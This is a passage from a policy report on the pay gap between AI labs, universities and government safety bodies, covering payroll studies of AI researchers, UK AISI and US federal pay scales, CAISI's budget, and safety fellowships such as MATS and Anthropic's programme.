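The best evidence on how this gap developed comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which used payroll records to follow the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021.

They started with a database of academic papers that lists each author's name and institution. For each author, they searched US Census Bureau records for people with a matching name who lived within 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates, so they looked for one who had been on the institution's payroll within two years of the paper's publication. They found a match for 63% of authorships. They could then use the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance to see what each person earned every quarter, even if the person never published again.

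They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published most often in AI or one of six related fields, such as machine learning, computer vision or data science. One paper was enough, so the sample includes doctoral students as well as famous professors. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and nonprofits.

The gap widened most among the highest earners. In 2001, AI researchers at the 99th percentile of pay in their sector earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in academia (all amounts in 2015 dollars). By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, so the difference had grown from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. That is an increase of about 400%, compared with 75% among scientists in all fields.

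Further down the pay scale, the gap was much smaller. At the 90th percentile, industry pay rose from $236,300 to $517,300, while academic pay rose from $183,500 to $185,700. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. These are geometric means, which give less weight to very high earners than ordinary averages do. A typical AI researcher who chose a university over industry in that decade therefore gave up tens of thousands of dollars a year.

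Average pay for academic AI researchers rose from $73,000 in 2001 to $87,000 in 2021, but prices rose faster, so their average real pay fell by 22%. Real pay for academic scientists as a whole fell by less than 1%. Akcigit and colleagues think the larger fall in AI probably reflects the field's growth, which lowered the average by bringing in more doctoral students and part-time teachers on low pay.

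The records leave out most consulting income, which employers don't report for unemployment insurance, so some professors earned more than the figures show. The records include exercised options and vested shares but not unexercised options, so they capture much of the stock pay at a listed company such as Google but far less at a private one.

The data also end a year before the release of ChatGPT and four years before Meta's largest offers. The gap at the top is almost certainly larger now, and the gap for an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab may have grown even faster. Epoch AI estimates that $1 million a year is now normal pay at a frontier lab, whereas in 2021 it would have put someone well inside the top 10% of AI researchers in industry.

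### Who leaves

The share of AI researchers in the payroll data who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The number in academia still roughly tripled, from about 3,800 in the first years of the data to 12,000 in the last, but the number in industry grew more than sixfold, from 3,500 to 22,500. Much of the shift came from people who went into industry early and never held a professorship.

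In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 people who had published computer science conference papers to online career profiles. They found that between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after their degree fell from 61% to 47%, while the share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%.

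Among researchers already in academia, younger ones are the most likely to leave. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over, according to Akcigit and colleagues. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

After 2017, a larger share of the young academics who left went to large, established companies (more than 20 years old, with over 1,000 staff). Each year 3.8% of young academics moved to such a company, up from 2.6%, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 at about that time. OpenAI and Anthropic are still far too young to count as established, so these figures provide little information about moves to them.

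Companies seem to use academic success to decide whom to hire. Miserocchi and colleagues tested this with submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. They compared authors whose papers ICLR accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected despite similar scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, with the largest effect among students and postdocs.

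Highly cited early-career researchers are especially likely to leave for industry. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, which estimates that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in career stage as well as citations, so the ratio does not measure the effect of citations alone.

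### What happens to their research

To measure what changes when AI researchers leave academia for industry, Akcigit and colleagues compared them with others who moved from one university to another. They matched people by age, field and year, and covered moves between 2004 and 2018. Other movers make a fairer comparison than the average professor because people who change jobs may be more ambitious than those who stay, or less happy where they are.

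The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If the leavers' output halved while the university movers' output stayed the same, the estimated effect would be a 50% fall, but if both halved, the estimate would be zero. The table shows how the leavers' papers and earnings changed relative to those of the university movers.

| Time since the move | Papers per year | Earnings |
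|---|---|---|
| Year of the move | −25% | +34% |
| 1 year | −49% | +45% |
| 2 years | −59% | +57% |
| 3 years | −65% | +63% |

The leavers had been publishing about two papers a year. A 65% fall would leave them with roughly two papers every three years.

Patents, by contrast, rose by 530% after three years. The leavers started with an average of only 0.06 patents a year, so this rise would bring them to about one every two and a half years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about double the original rate to 18 times it.

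The 63% figure means that the leavers' earnings grew by that much relative to the university movers' earnings, not that they ended up earning 63% more. Before moving, the leavers earned about 37% less on average, probably because more of them were doctoral students or postdocs, so a relative gain of 63% would bring them roughly level. This calculation is crude because the two averages mix people of different ages, but it shows that the figure doesn't measure how much more industry pays for the same job.

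Moving to industry probably causes most of the fall in publishing. The two groups' output followed similar trends before the move, and the gap opened in the year of the move and then widened. A company can restrict what its researchers publish and give them work that doesn't lead to papers. But the researchers weren't assigned to jobs at random. Someone tired of writing papers is more likely to take a company job, and might have published less anywhere. The analysis also leaves out people who returned to a university within about four years, who may have kept publishing more than those who stayed in industry.

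Miserocchi and colleagues reached a similar result with different data. Five years after moving to one of the six large companies, researchers were publishing 57% less than those who had entered tenure-track jobs (the path to a permanent professorship). Their output fell by 46% in AI and by 65% in other areas of computer science. Miserocchi and colleagues estimated that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record, along with nearly 2,000 in the rest of computer science. They are cautious about this estimate because the researchers' output had been rising steeply before they moved. The estimate is too high if they were publishing more in order to get hired, and too low if their output would have kept rising at a university.

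Evidence is mixed on the quality of the papers researchers still publish after leaving. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies later produced more AI papers in the most cited 10%, but fewer in other areas of computer science. The difference may come from which companies each study covers and how it measures influence.

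Neither study can measure work that a company keeps secret. If a lab publishes a researcher's routine results and holds back her best idea, her work will look less novel even if it has improved. The public still loses something, because nobody outside the company can use or check the idea.

### What happens to the students

Professors also teach, so their students can lose out when they leave. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who took company jobs or founded startups between 2004 and 2018. One did so in 2004 and 40 did in 2018. By then, the professors leaving in a single year accounted for almost 19% of all citations to AI professors at their universities, up from around 5% before 2012.

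They then looked at 504 graduates who had founded AI startups. Where more tenured professors had left four to six years before a class graduated, fewer of its members founded AI startups, and those who did raised less money. An increase of one standard deviation in departures was associated with about 5% fewer founders and 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less per startup.

The timing suggests that lost teaching is the reason. Departures four to six years before graduation mostly happened before the students enrolled, so most of those students never learned from the professor. Departures one to three years before graduation had a weaker effect, presumably because the professor had already taught the students something. Gofman and Jin found no effect on startups in other areas of information technology, so a general decline at the university is an unlikely explanation. They also did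 not find that the best doctoral students had started going elsewhere.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. For funding, one standard deviation is only an extra 1.2% of the AI faculty leaving each year. The average university in the study had seven AI professors, and the model, taken literally, implies that losing one tenured professor during the three-year window would cut its graduates' startup funding by about 60%. That seems too much for one person's teaching to explain.

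A good replacement can prevent the harm. *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021), an article on follow-up work, reported no measurable effect on startups when a university replaced a departing professor with someone of similar standing. The effect was worse when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked institution. But to hire an equally good professor, a university has to compete with the labs for the same few people.

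Schneier and Sanders argue that universities should not try to match the labs' pay. They would instead raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, limit the growth of top professors' salaries, and compete on intellectual freedom and public service. The evidence partly supports them. Raising ten postdocs from $66,500 to $100,000 would cost about $335,000 a year, less than half the cost of matching a $1 million offer to one full professor, and young researchers are the most likely to leave. But a postdoc earning $100,000 would still make far less than at a lab, and a university that lost its senior AI professors would have nobody to supervise its AI postdocs.

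### Leave and joint appointments

Many academics work for companies without giving up their university posts. Of the 211 professors whom Gofman and Jin identified, 70 kept a university affiliation. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers had a second job outside academia in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. Both figures are too low because they leave out most consulting.

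Gofman found that joint appointments harmed student startups more than complete departures did, even though the university keeps some of the professor's time. A professor who is mostly at a company has less time for students, and the university can't hire a full-time replacement while she holds her post. The professors who get such deals also tend to be the most prominent, so their absence may matter more for that reason alone.

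In 2026 the labs also recruited outside computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Google had hired the economist Alexander Imas and that Anthropic had hired the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek. In July the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI's safety division, minutes after receiving the most prestigious award in his field. All four are on leave from their universities, as is OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

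Leave gives these researchers data and computing power that they would not have at a university, and they can bring what they learn back to their students. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku she was confident the new economists would push their companies to release more data.

When university researchers join AI labs, governments and journalists lose a source of independent advice, and few others know the subject as well. An economist on a lab's payroll may not be free to publish a finding that hurts the company. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so nobody can check the claim.

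This is harder for the public to notice when a researcher keeps a university title. Someone introduced as a Stanford professor sounds independent, even if Anthropic is paying her salary that year. In July the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, named Jones to a task force on AI. Anthropic said he serves as an independent expert. Outsiders can't tell whether his advice differs from what he would have given at Stanford, though it may well be the same.

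The prospect of a lab job can also influence academics who never take one. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. A researcher in that position has a reason to avoid topics or conclusions that might put off a future employer. Casper has publicly promised never to work for a big technology company, but he would accept money from AI labs through a third party.

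Universities could reduce these problems by approving leave only if the contract protects the right to publish, and by requiring staff on leave to name the company whenever they comment on AI. Neither rule would help with people who hold back because they hope to be hired, or with those who return from leave still owning the company's stock.

### How far this applies to safety research

None of these studies looks at safety researchers separately. In 2021, when the payroll data end, they were a tiny part of the field, and many published on blogs and forums that databases of academic papers don't cover. The definition of an AI researcher would also leave out Tsimerman, who has published mainly in pure mathematics.

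The pay figures are probably the findings that apply best to safety researchers, because labs and universities both seem to pay most of them on much the same scales as other AI researchers.

The 65% fall in publishing is harder to apply to safety research. A researcher who left Berkeley for METR would count as having moved to industry, although METR publishes much of its work. Labs may also be more willing to publish safety methods than techniques that make their models more capable, since safety methods reveal less to competitors. The fall in safety papers could therefore be smaller than 65%. It may not be smaller for work that criticises a lab's own models or conduct, because the lab has the most to lose from publishing it.

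The loss is also likely to vary by topic. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies focus their research on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. An alignment researcher who moves to a lab may well continue the same work there, with access to unreleased models that no university has, while someone who studies how deployed systems harm people is more likely to stop that work after taking a lab job.

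The findings on students concern startups, but they may matter most for AI safety, which already has too few supervisors. A professor who leaves for a lab can still do good research there but no longer trains doctoral students, some of whom would have gone on to work at nonprofits and government institutes.

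## What can governments pay, and what special pay scales have they created?

The British government pays senior AI safety researchers up to £145,000 a year, almost twice the base salary for their civil service level. That maximum was worth about $194,000 in late October 2026, at the rate of $1.34 to the pound in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The ordinary ceiling for American federal employees is close to that, at $197,200 in 2026. METR's lowest salary offer for technical researchers in mid-2026 was about $286,000, well above both limits.

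### AISI's pay scale

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary plus an allowance for scarce technical skills. Its *Expression of Interest* for researchers with ideas about controlling and investigating future AI agents puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, on a five-level scale. The posting is undated but was online in August 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
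|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

The allowance is ordinary pay, not a conditional bonus. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that the split between base salary and allowance is civil service terminology. The split does affect pensions, because AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. At Level 7, the contribution on the £74,605 base salary is £21,613, which brings the total package to £166,613. A contribution on the full £145,000 of salary and allowance would be £42,007, about £20,400 more.

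Most civil servants get this contribution as a promised retirement income rather than a pot of money. In their main pension scheme, each year of work adds 2.32% of that year's pensionable salary to their annual pension. A year at Level 7 therefore adds about £1,730 to a researcher's annual pension, and would add about £3,360 if the allowance were pensionable.

AISI used to split the same totals differently. An older posting, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher*, listed a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at Level 7. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. At today's contribution rate, the change adds about £1,690 a year to employer pension contributions. The other levels changed in the same way, so AISI seems to have absorbed rises in civil service base pay by cutting the allowance. A new recruit at a given level gets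 the same cash as before, although prices have risen. METR, by contrast, raised its minimum salary for researchers by 14% between December 2025 and June 2026.

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, probably because they belong to the same civil service grade. The main advantage of an allowance for the government is that it can pay an AI researcher £70,000 extra without giving a raise to every policy adviser and accountant on her grade.

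Most government computing specialists come under a central pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) staff. It covers jobs such as software developer and data scientist, and lets departments pay more for certain skills. AISI keeps its research jobs outside the framework because it says they require deep expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. This leaves AISI freer to base allowances on what researchers could earn elsewhere, instead of fitting them into job descriptions meant for other kinds of work.

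A few people may earn more than the top of the scale. In an advertisement for a research director, the AI Security Institute said it generally paid senior technical staff £105,000 to £145,000 but would consider more for that job. For years, new public appointments at £150,000 or above needed a Treasury minister's approval, which may be why the scale ends just below that.

### How AISI compares with other British employers

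The allowance makes a large difference even at the bottom of the scale. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a national AI research charity that gets much of its money from the government, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for an offensive security researcher. The researcher would study how AI could help attackers break into computer systems, as part of a government AI security programme. AISI's cyber security researchers do related work, testing how well AI models carry out attacks, and their scale starts at £65,000, which is 26% more than the Turing Institute's maximum.

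Without the allowance, AISI would pay less than the Turing Institute, because its Level 3 base of £39,850 is below the Turing Institute's minimum. The two jobs are not equivalent, since the Turing Institute asked for less AI expertise: it welcomed deep knowledge of machine learning but did not require it. However, applicants needed practical experience of offensive security or similar research, and had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance that usually requires ten years of residence in the UK. The contract lasted only two years.

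Other jobs at the Turing Institute paid more. Two in the same defence and security team offered £54,612 to £61,000, and two in the environment team offered £78,004 to £89,633. Even the highest of these salaries is below the middle of AISI's scale.

AISI also compares fairly well with Apollo Research, a private testing company whose London posting offered £100,000 to £200,000 plus equity in early 2026. AISI's maximum is close to the middle of that range. An AISI researcher with several years' experience could therefore gain up to £55,000 a year in salary by moving to Apollo, plus shares that might be worthless. A frontier lab would usually offer her far more.

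Over four years, a Level 7 researcher would earn £580,000, or about $777,000, before pension. Someone on METR's mid-2026 minimum would earn $1.14 million in the same time. By Epoch AI's estimate of around $1 million a year, most frontier lab researchers would earn about $4 million. Many of those lab researchers are in California, where salaries and living costs are higher than in London, so the gap with a London lab may be smaller.

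### Hiring without open competition

AISI also needed permission to hire quickly. British law normally requires the civil service to choose people on merit through fair and open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission enforces this requirement. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying.

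Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. In 2024 AISI asked for exemptions on the first ground. Its department argued that it had to set up the team urgently, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.

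The Commission responded with "class approvals", which cover a type of job instead of a named person. AISI could hire a small number of people without open competition if it met agreed conditions, including several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used the approvals and later let it make more such appointments. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

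This speeds up hiring, but someone whom AISI's recruiters don't know may never learn of a job, and managers have more room to favour friends or former colleagues. The interviews and monitoring reduce that risk, and the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. Specialists hired by exception get only fixed-term jobs, so they may give up unvested stock for work that is not well paid by lab standards.

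In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. For evidence they link to the Commission's account, which gives no figures on how many people AISI hired this way or how long it took. A regulator is also likely to describe its own scheme favourably. The careers of AISI's leaders are better evidence, since several came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

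AISI has other advantages as a recruiter. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, although some jobs need security clearance. It also offers access to several labs' unreleased models, which a researcher at one lab would not normally have. But that access depends on the labs' goodwill. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. If this happened often, researchers would lose one of the best reasons to accept a lower salary there.

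### Could AISI pay more?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is still working on its pay arrangements and has advertised for a pay and reward lead, whose job would cover the technical allowance and staff retention.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI on 24 October, on top of annual funding that AISI puts at £66 million. The Treasury described the money as an investment in testing, research and technical standards. That description does not mention salaries, though staff pay is most of the cost of testing and research.

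AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The best-known parts of the letter are two passages that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee the next day. Both concern how fast AI is advancing and whether people will be able to control it, and neither makes a case for higher pay. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he also called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs, which would require more of the researchers whom AISI and the labs both want.

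A moderate raise would be cheap. If AISI increased the allowance by £50,000 for each of 100 technical staff, it would pay £5 million a year, plus £750,000 in employers' national insurance, a payroll tax. It wouldn't pay extra pension contributions, because it doesn't make them on the allowance. The total of £5.75 million is less than 9% of its £66 million.

The cost to the government as a whole would be lower still. A researcher who already earns £145,000 pays 47% income tax and national insurance on any raise, and one part of government pays the employer's national insurance to another. If all 100 researchers earned that salary, the net cost to the taxpayer would be about £2.65 million a year.

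The top salary would then be £195,000 ($261,000), which is still below METR's minimum but more than the Prime Minister earns. Ministers may find that harder to defend than the cost, as would any manager whose staff on the same grade earn less than half as much.

Matching the labs' pay would still be unaffordable. Raising the pay of 100 researchers from £145,000 to $1 million each would use up all of the extra £120 million in two years.

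### American pay ceilings

Most white-collar employees of the US government are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. The government adds a percentage that depends on where they work, but the total can't exceed the rate for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. That rate is $197,200 in 2026.

The pay ceiling matters most where AI researchers earn the most. In the San Francisco area, an employee on the highest grade reaches it at the third of ten steps, and the remaining seven steps bring no further raise.

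NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has its own pay system. Since the 1980s it has grouped staff into a few broad bands, each equivalent to one or more General Schedule grades. A manager can offer a new scientist a salary anywhere in a band and link later raises to performance. This helps NIST hire very able young people who might otherwise have to start on a low grade and wait years for promotion. But NIST's bands have the same $197,200 cap.

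Agencies have several ways around the ceiling:

| Exception | What it allows | Limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior scientific posts | A higher scale for a small number of leading scientists | $228,000 |
| Retention incentive | Up to 25% on top of salary for an employee who is likely to leave | $253,100 in total pay for the year |
| Critical pay authority | A higher salary for a job that needs exceptional expertise and is critical to an important mission | $253,100, or more if the President approves |

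A NIST researcher on $197,200 could get a retention incentive of up to $49,300, for a total of $246,500. Critical pay could raise her base salary to $253,100, the official rate for cabinet secretaries. To use critical pay, an agency must persuade the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, that it can't otherwise recruit or keep someone good enough. The law allows at most 800 critical-pay positions across the government at a time, and agencies have historically used only a small fraction of them.

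Even with critical pay, she would earn about $32,000 less than METR's minimum unless the President approved a higher salary. Congress has exempted several financial regulators from the General Schedule's limits, but not NIST.

Direct hire authority, like AISI's class approvals, makes hiring faster without raising pay. It lets an agency skip much of the usual process of rating and ranking applicants when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The Office of Personnel Management granted it across the government for several kinds of AI job in December 2023. It does little for foreign researchers, because most federal jobs are open only to American citizens, while AISI can choose from a much larger group.

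CAISI's federal employees are paid under NIST's pay bands. It is unclear how many joined through direct hire, or whether any receive critical pay. Schemes such as US Tech Force can bring in more technologists for a year or two, but they leave these pay ceilings in place.

### CAISSI's budget and directors

CAISI couldn't hire many people at these salaries anyway. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House…* (2026). The fraction may be closer to one-ninth, since AISI's £66 million was worth about $88 million in October, and AISI's extra £120 million will widen the difference.

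If CAISI spent the whole $10 million on salaries of $197,200, it could employ 50 researchers but would have nothing left for their health insurance and pensions, or for the computing power they need to test models. The same sum would cover one year's average stock pay for fewer than seven OpenAI employees.

Using critical pay would reduce the number further. Raising 20 researchers from $197,200 to $253,100 would cost $1.1 million a year, or 11% of CAISI's budget. AISI could give its whole technical staff a £50,000 raise for a smaller share of its funding. A higher pay ceiling would help CAISI much less than AISI unless Congress also gave CAISI more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

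CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. According to ABC News, the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was filling in as director. Other staff have also left. Former officials said the center had started to report informally to the White House, which raises questions about its independence.

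There is no sign that pay caused the turnover at the top, and a higher salary would not have protected a director whom the government wanted to remove. But the turnover makes low pay harder to accept. A researcher who leaves a lab for CAISI may forfeit millions of dollars in unvested stock, and in 2026 she could not be confident that whoever hired her would still be there when she arrived. The federal pension is little help, because she has to stay five years to qualify.

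### The EU AI Office and other institutes

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has legal powers over the companies whose models it examines. It pays its staff on the Commission's ordinary pay scales.

The office has recruited many of its technology specialists as contract agents in function group IV, the highest of the Commission's four groups for contract staff. New recruits enter at grade 13, 14 or 16, depending on experience. Their basic salary is roughly €4,400 a month at grade 13 and €6,400 at grade 16, or about €53,000 to €77,000 a year. These contracts can last no more than six years in total. Permanent officials and some temporary staff are on a higher scale, which starts at around €6,000 a month for graduates.

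The jobs are worth more than these figures. EU employees pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax. Those who move from another country usually get an expatriation allowance of 16%, and parents also get allowances for their children. An experienced contract agent from abroad would earn about €89,000 a year before tax, and would probably keep more of it than someone with the same salary at a Belgian company.

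That pay may be attractive to a policy specialist or a recent graduate, but much less so to an experienced AI researcher, who could earn more at AISI and many times more at a lab. The Commission has no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance on these scales, so it can't easily pay a machine learning engineer more than a lawyer on the same grade.

Some countries rely on universities instead of hiring many researchers into government. Singapore based its AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute and funds part of the research through grants to academics. This avoids civil service pay rules, but universities set most of the salaries, and they also have trouble competing with the labs.

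### British and American pay compared

The table shows annual cash pay without pensions, at $1.34 to the pound. The British figures are advertised salaries, and the American ones are legal limits that few employees reach.

| Body | Job or limit | Date | Local currency | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Offensive security researcher | June 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 | $61,000–$69,000 |
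| AISI | Level 3 researcher | Online in August 2026 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$101,000 |
| AISI | Level 5 researcher | Online in August 2026 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$154,000 |
| AISI | Level 7 researcher | Online in August 2026 | £145,000 | $194,000 |
| NIST, including CAISSI | Ordinary ceiling | 2026 | $197,200 | $197,200 |
| US federal agencies | Critical pay without the President's approval | 2026 | $253,100 | $253,100 |

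## Can fellowships, secondments and philanthropy close the gap?

Most fellowships and secondments don't change what people earn in the long run. They pay people to work on AI safety or policy for three months to two years, after which they must find a job at whatever salary employers offer. Philanthropy can raise salaries for longer, as it has at METR. But much of the new money comes from people and foundations that own stock in the labs, which raises doubts about the independence of anyone they fund.

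### Training fellowships

MATS runs a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London, where newcomers do research under a mentor, often one from a lab. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. When it advertised its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS said that over 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month.

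Anthropic pays its trainees far more. Its four-month Fellows Program offered the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The American stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, which is slightly above the ordinary pay ceiling for US federal employees and a higher rate than almost any researcher at CAISI can earn. The British stipend, equivalent to about £120,000 a year, is more than AISI pays at Level 5.

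Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of past fellows have joined the company full time. At that rate, 200 fellows would give the company about 70 new safety staff, twice as many people as METR employed in August 2026. Anthropic says it has also helped many other fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. The public does benefit directly from the programme, because over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

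OpenAI began a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in September 2026. It runs until 5 February 2027, and OpenAI (2026) promised fellows a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to its internal systems. The first cohort hasn't finished, so there are no alumni whose careers can be tracked.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced the programme hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI must have planned the five-month fellowship before the article appeared, but it may have timed the announcement in response. Either way, temporary fellows without access to internal systems are a poor replacement for a permanent safety team.

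### Where fellows go next

MATS says that 75% of the fellows who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier posting, MATS put the figure at about 80% and added that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research. Neither figure separates alumni at labs from those at nonprofits, the distinction that matters most for the pay gap.

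The best attempt to separate them is *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The author calls these results directional because he produced them quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work. The sample includes only alumni who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

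The nonprofit majority may also not hold for technical researchers. Only a third of the profiles came from MATS, and several of the other programmes train people for policy work, where think tanks offer more jobs than labs do.

About 11% of the 647 went on to do another fellowship. Some may have needed longer to change careers. Others may have been unable to find a permanent job, in which case more fellowships would not help them much.

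None of the main programmes has published a comparison between its fellows and the people it rejected, so nobody knows how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. A programme could find out fairly easily from its own records by comparing applicants who scored just above the cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so if 70% of the first and 50% of the second were working in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship would probably explain most of the difference. Each cohort is small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also be weak evidence about the strongest fellows, who score far above the cutoff and may account for much of a programme's value.

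Funders have paid for these programmes without this evidence. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), argues that training and similar work has been extremely valuable and that people in the field underrate it. That may be right, since one success as substantial as Apollo Research could justify many ordinary placements. But the argument rests largely on the judgement of people who fund the programmes.

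Even a fellowship that brings in many new researchers does little to raise pay. It increases the supply of junior staff, which tends to hold their salaries down, while safety organisations are mainly short of senior people. If a lab offers a senior nonprofit researcher $1 million a year, having more recent fellows to hire doesn't help her employer match the offer.

### Placements in Washington

Other fellowships place technical people in policy jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work in federal agencies, Congress or think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The hosts gain staff without having to pay their salaries.

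Horizon's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 in 2026, and says that a large majority of alumni stay in policy and public service. TechCongress, which places technologists with members and committees of Congress, reports that 30 of the 123 fellows it has placed (24%) became full-time congressional staff. The others went on to a mix of public and private jobs.

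These programmes seem better than lab fellowships at keeping people in public service, but they pay much less. TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists a stipend of $96,750 a year for mid-career fellows, less than half the rate Anthropic pays its trainees. Someone who left a $1 million lab job for it would take a 90% pay cut. Fellows who become congressional staff then earn ordinary congressional salaries, which the fellowship does not raise.

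The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US law from 1970, offers a way around low government pay. It lets a university, a state or local government, or an approved nonprofit lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four. The employee can stay on the lender's payroll, and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of the salary. Companies can't use the law to lend their staff.

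An employee on loan to a federal agency can keep a salary above the federal ceiling. If METR qualified, it could lend CAISI a researcher who earns $286,000, about $89,000 more than NIST can normally pay its own scientists. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, has long borrowed professors this way at their university salaries.

Someone still has to pay a researcher on loan from METR to CAISSI. If CAISSI reimbursed METR in full, 20 such researchers would cost $5.7 million a year, more than half of CAISSI's $10 million budget. If METR's donors paid instead, private philanthropy would be subsidising a government agency, and METR would be without 20 of its roughly 35 staff. A loan is useful when an agency needs a particular skill for a year or two, but it doesn't change how many researchers there are or what they earn.

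### US Tech Force

US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025, is the largest of the government schemes. It aimed to recruit a first group of around 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force' aims to* (2025). For comparison, LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in about 250 people in a year, and that a similar fellowship, the US Digital Corps, had 70 people in its 2024 cohort.

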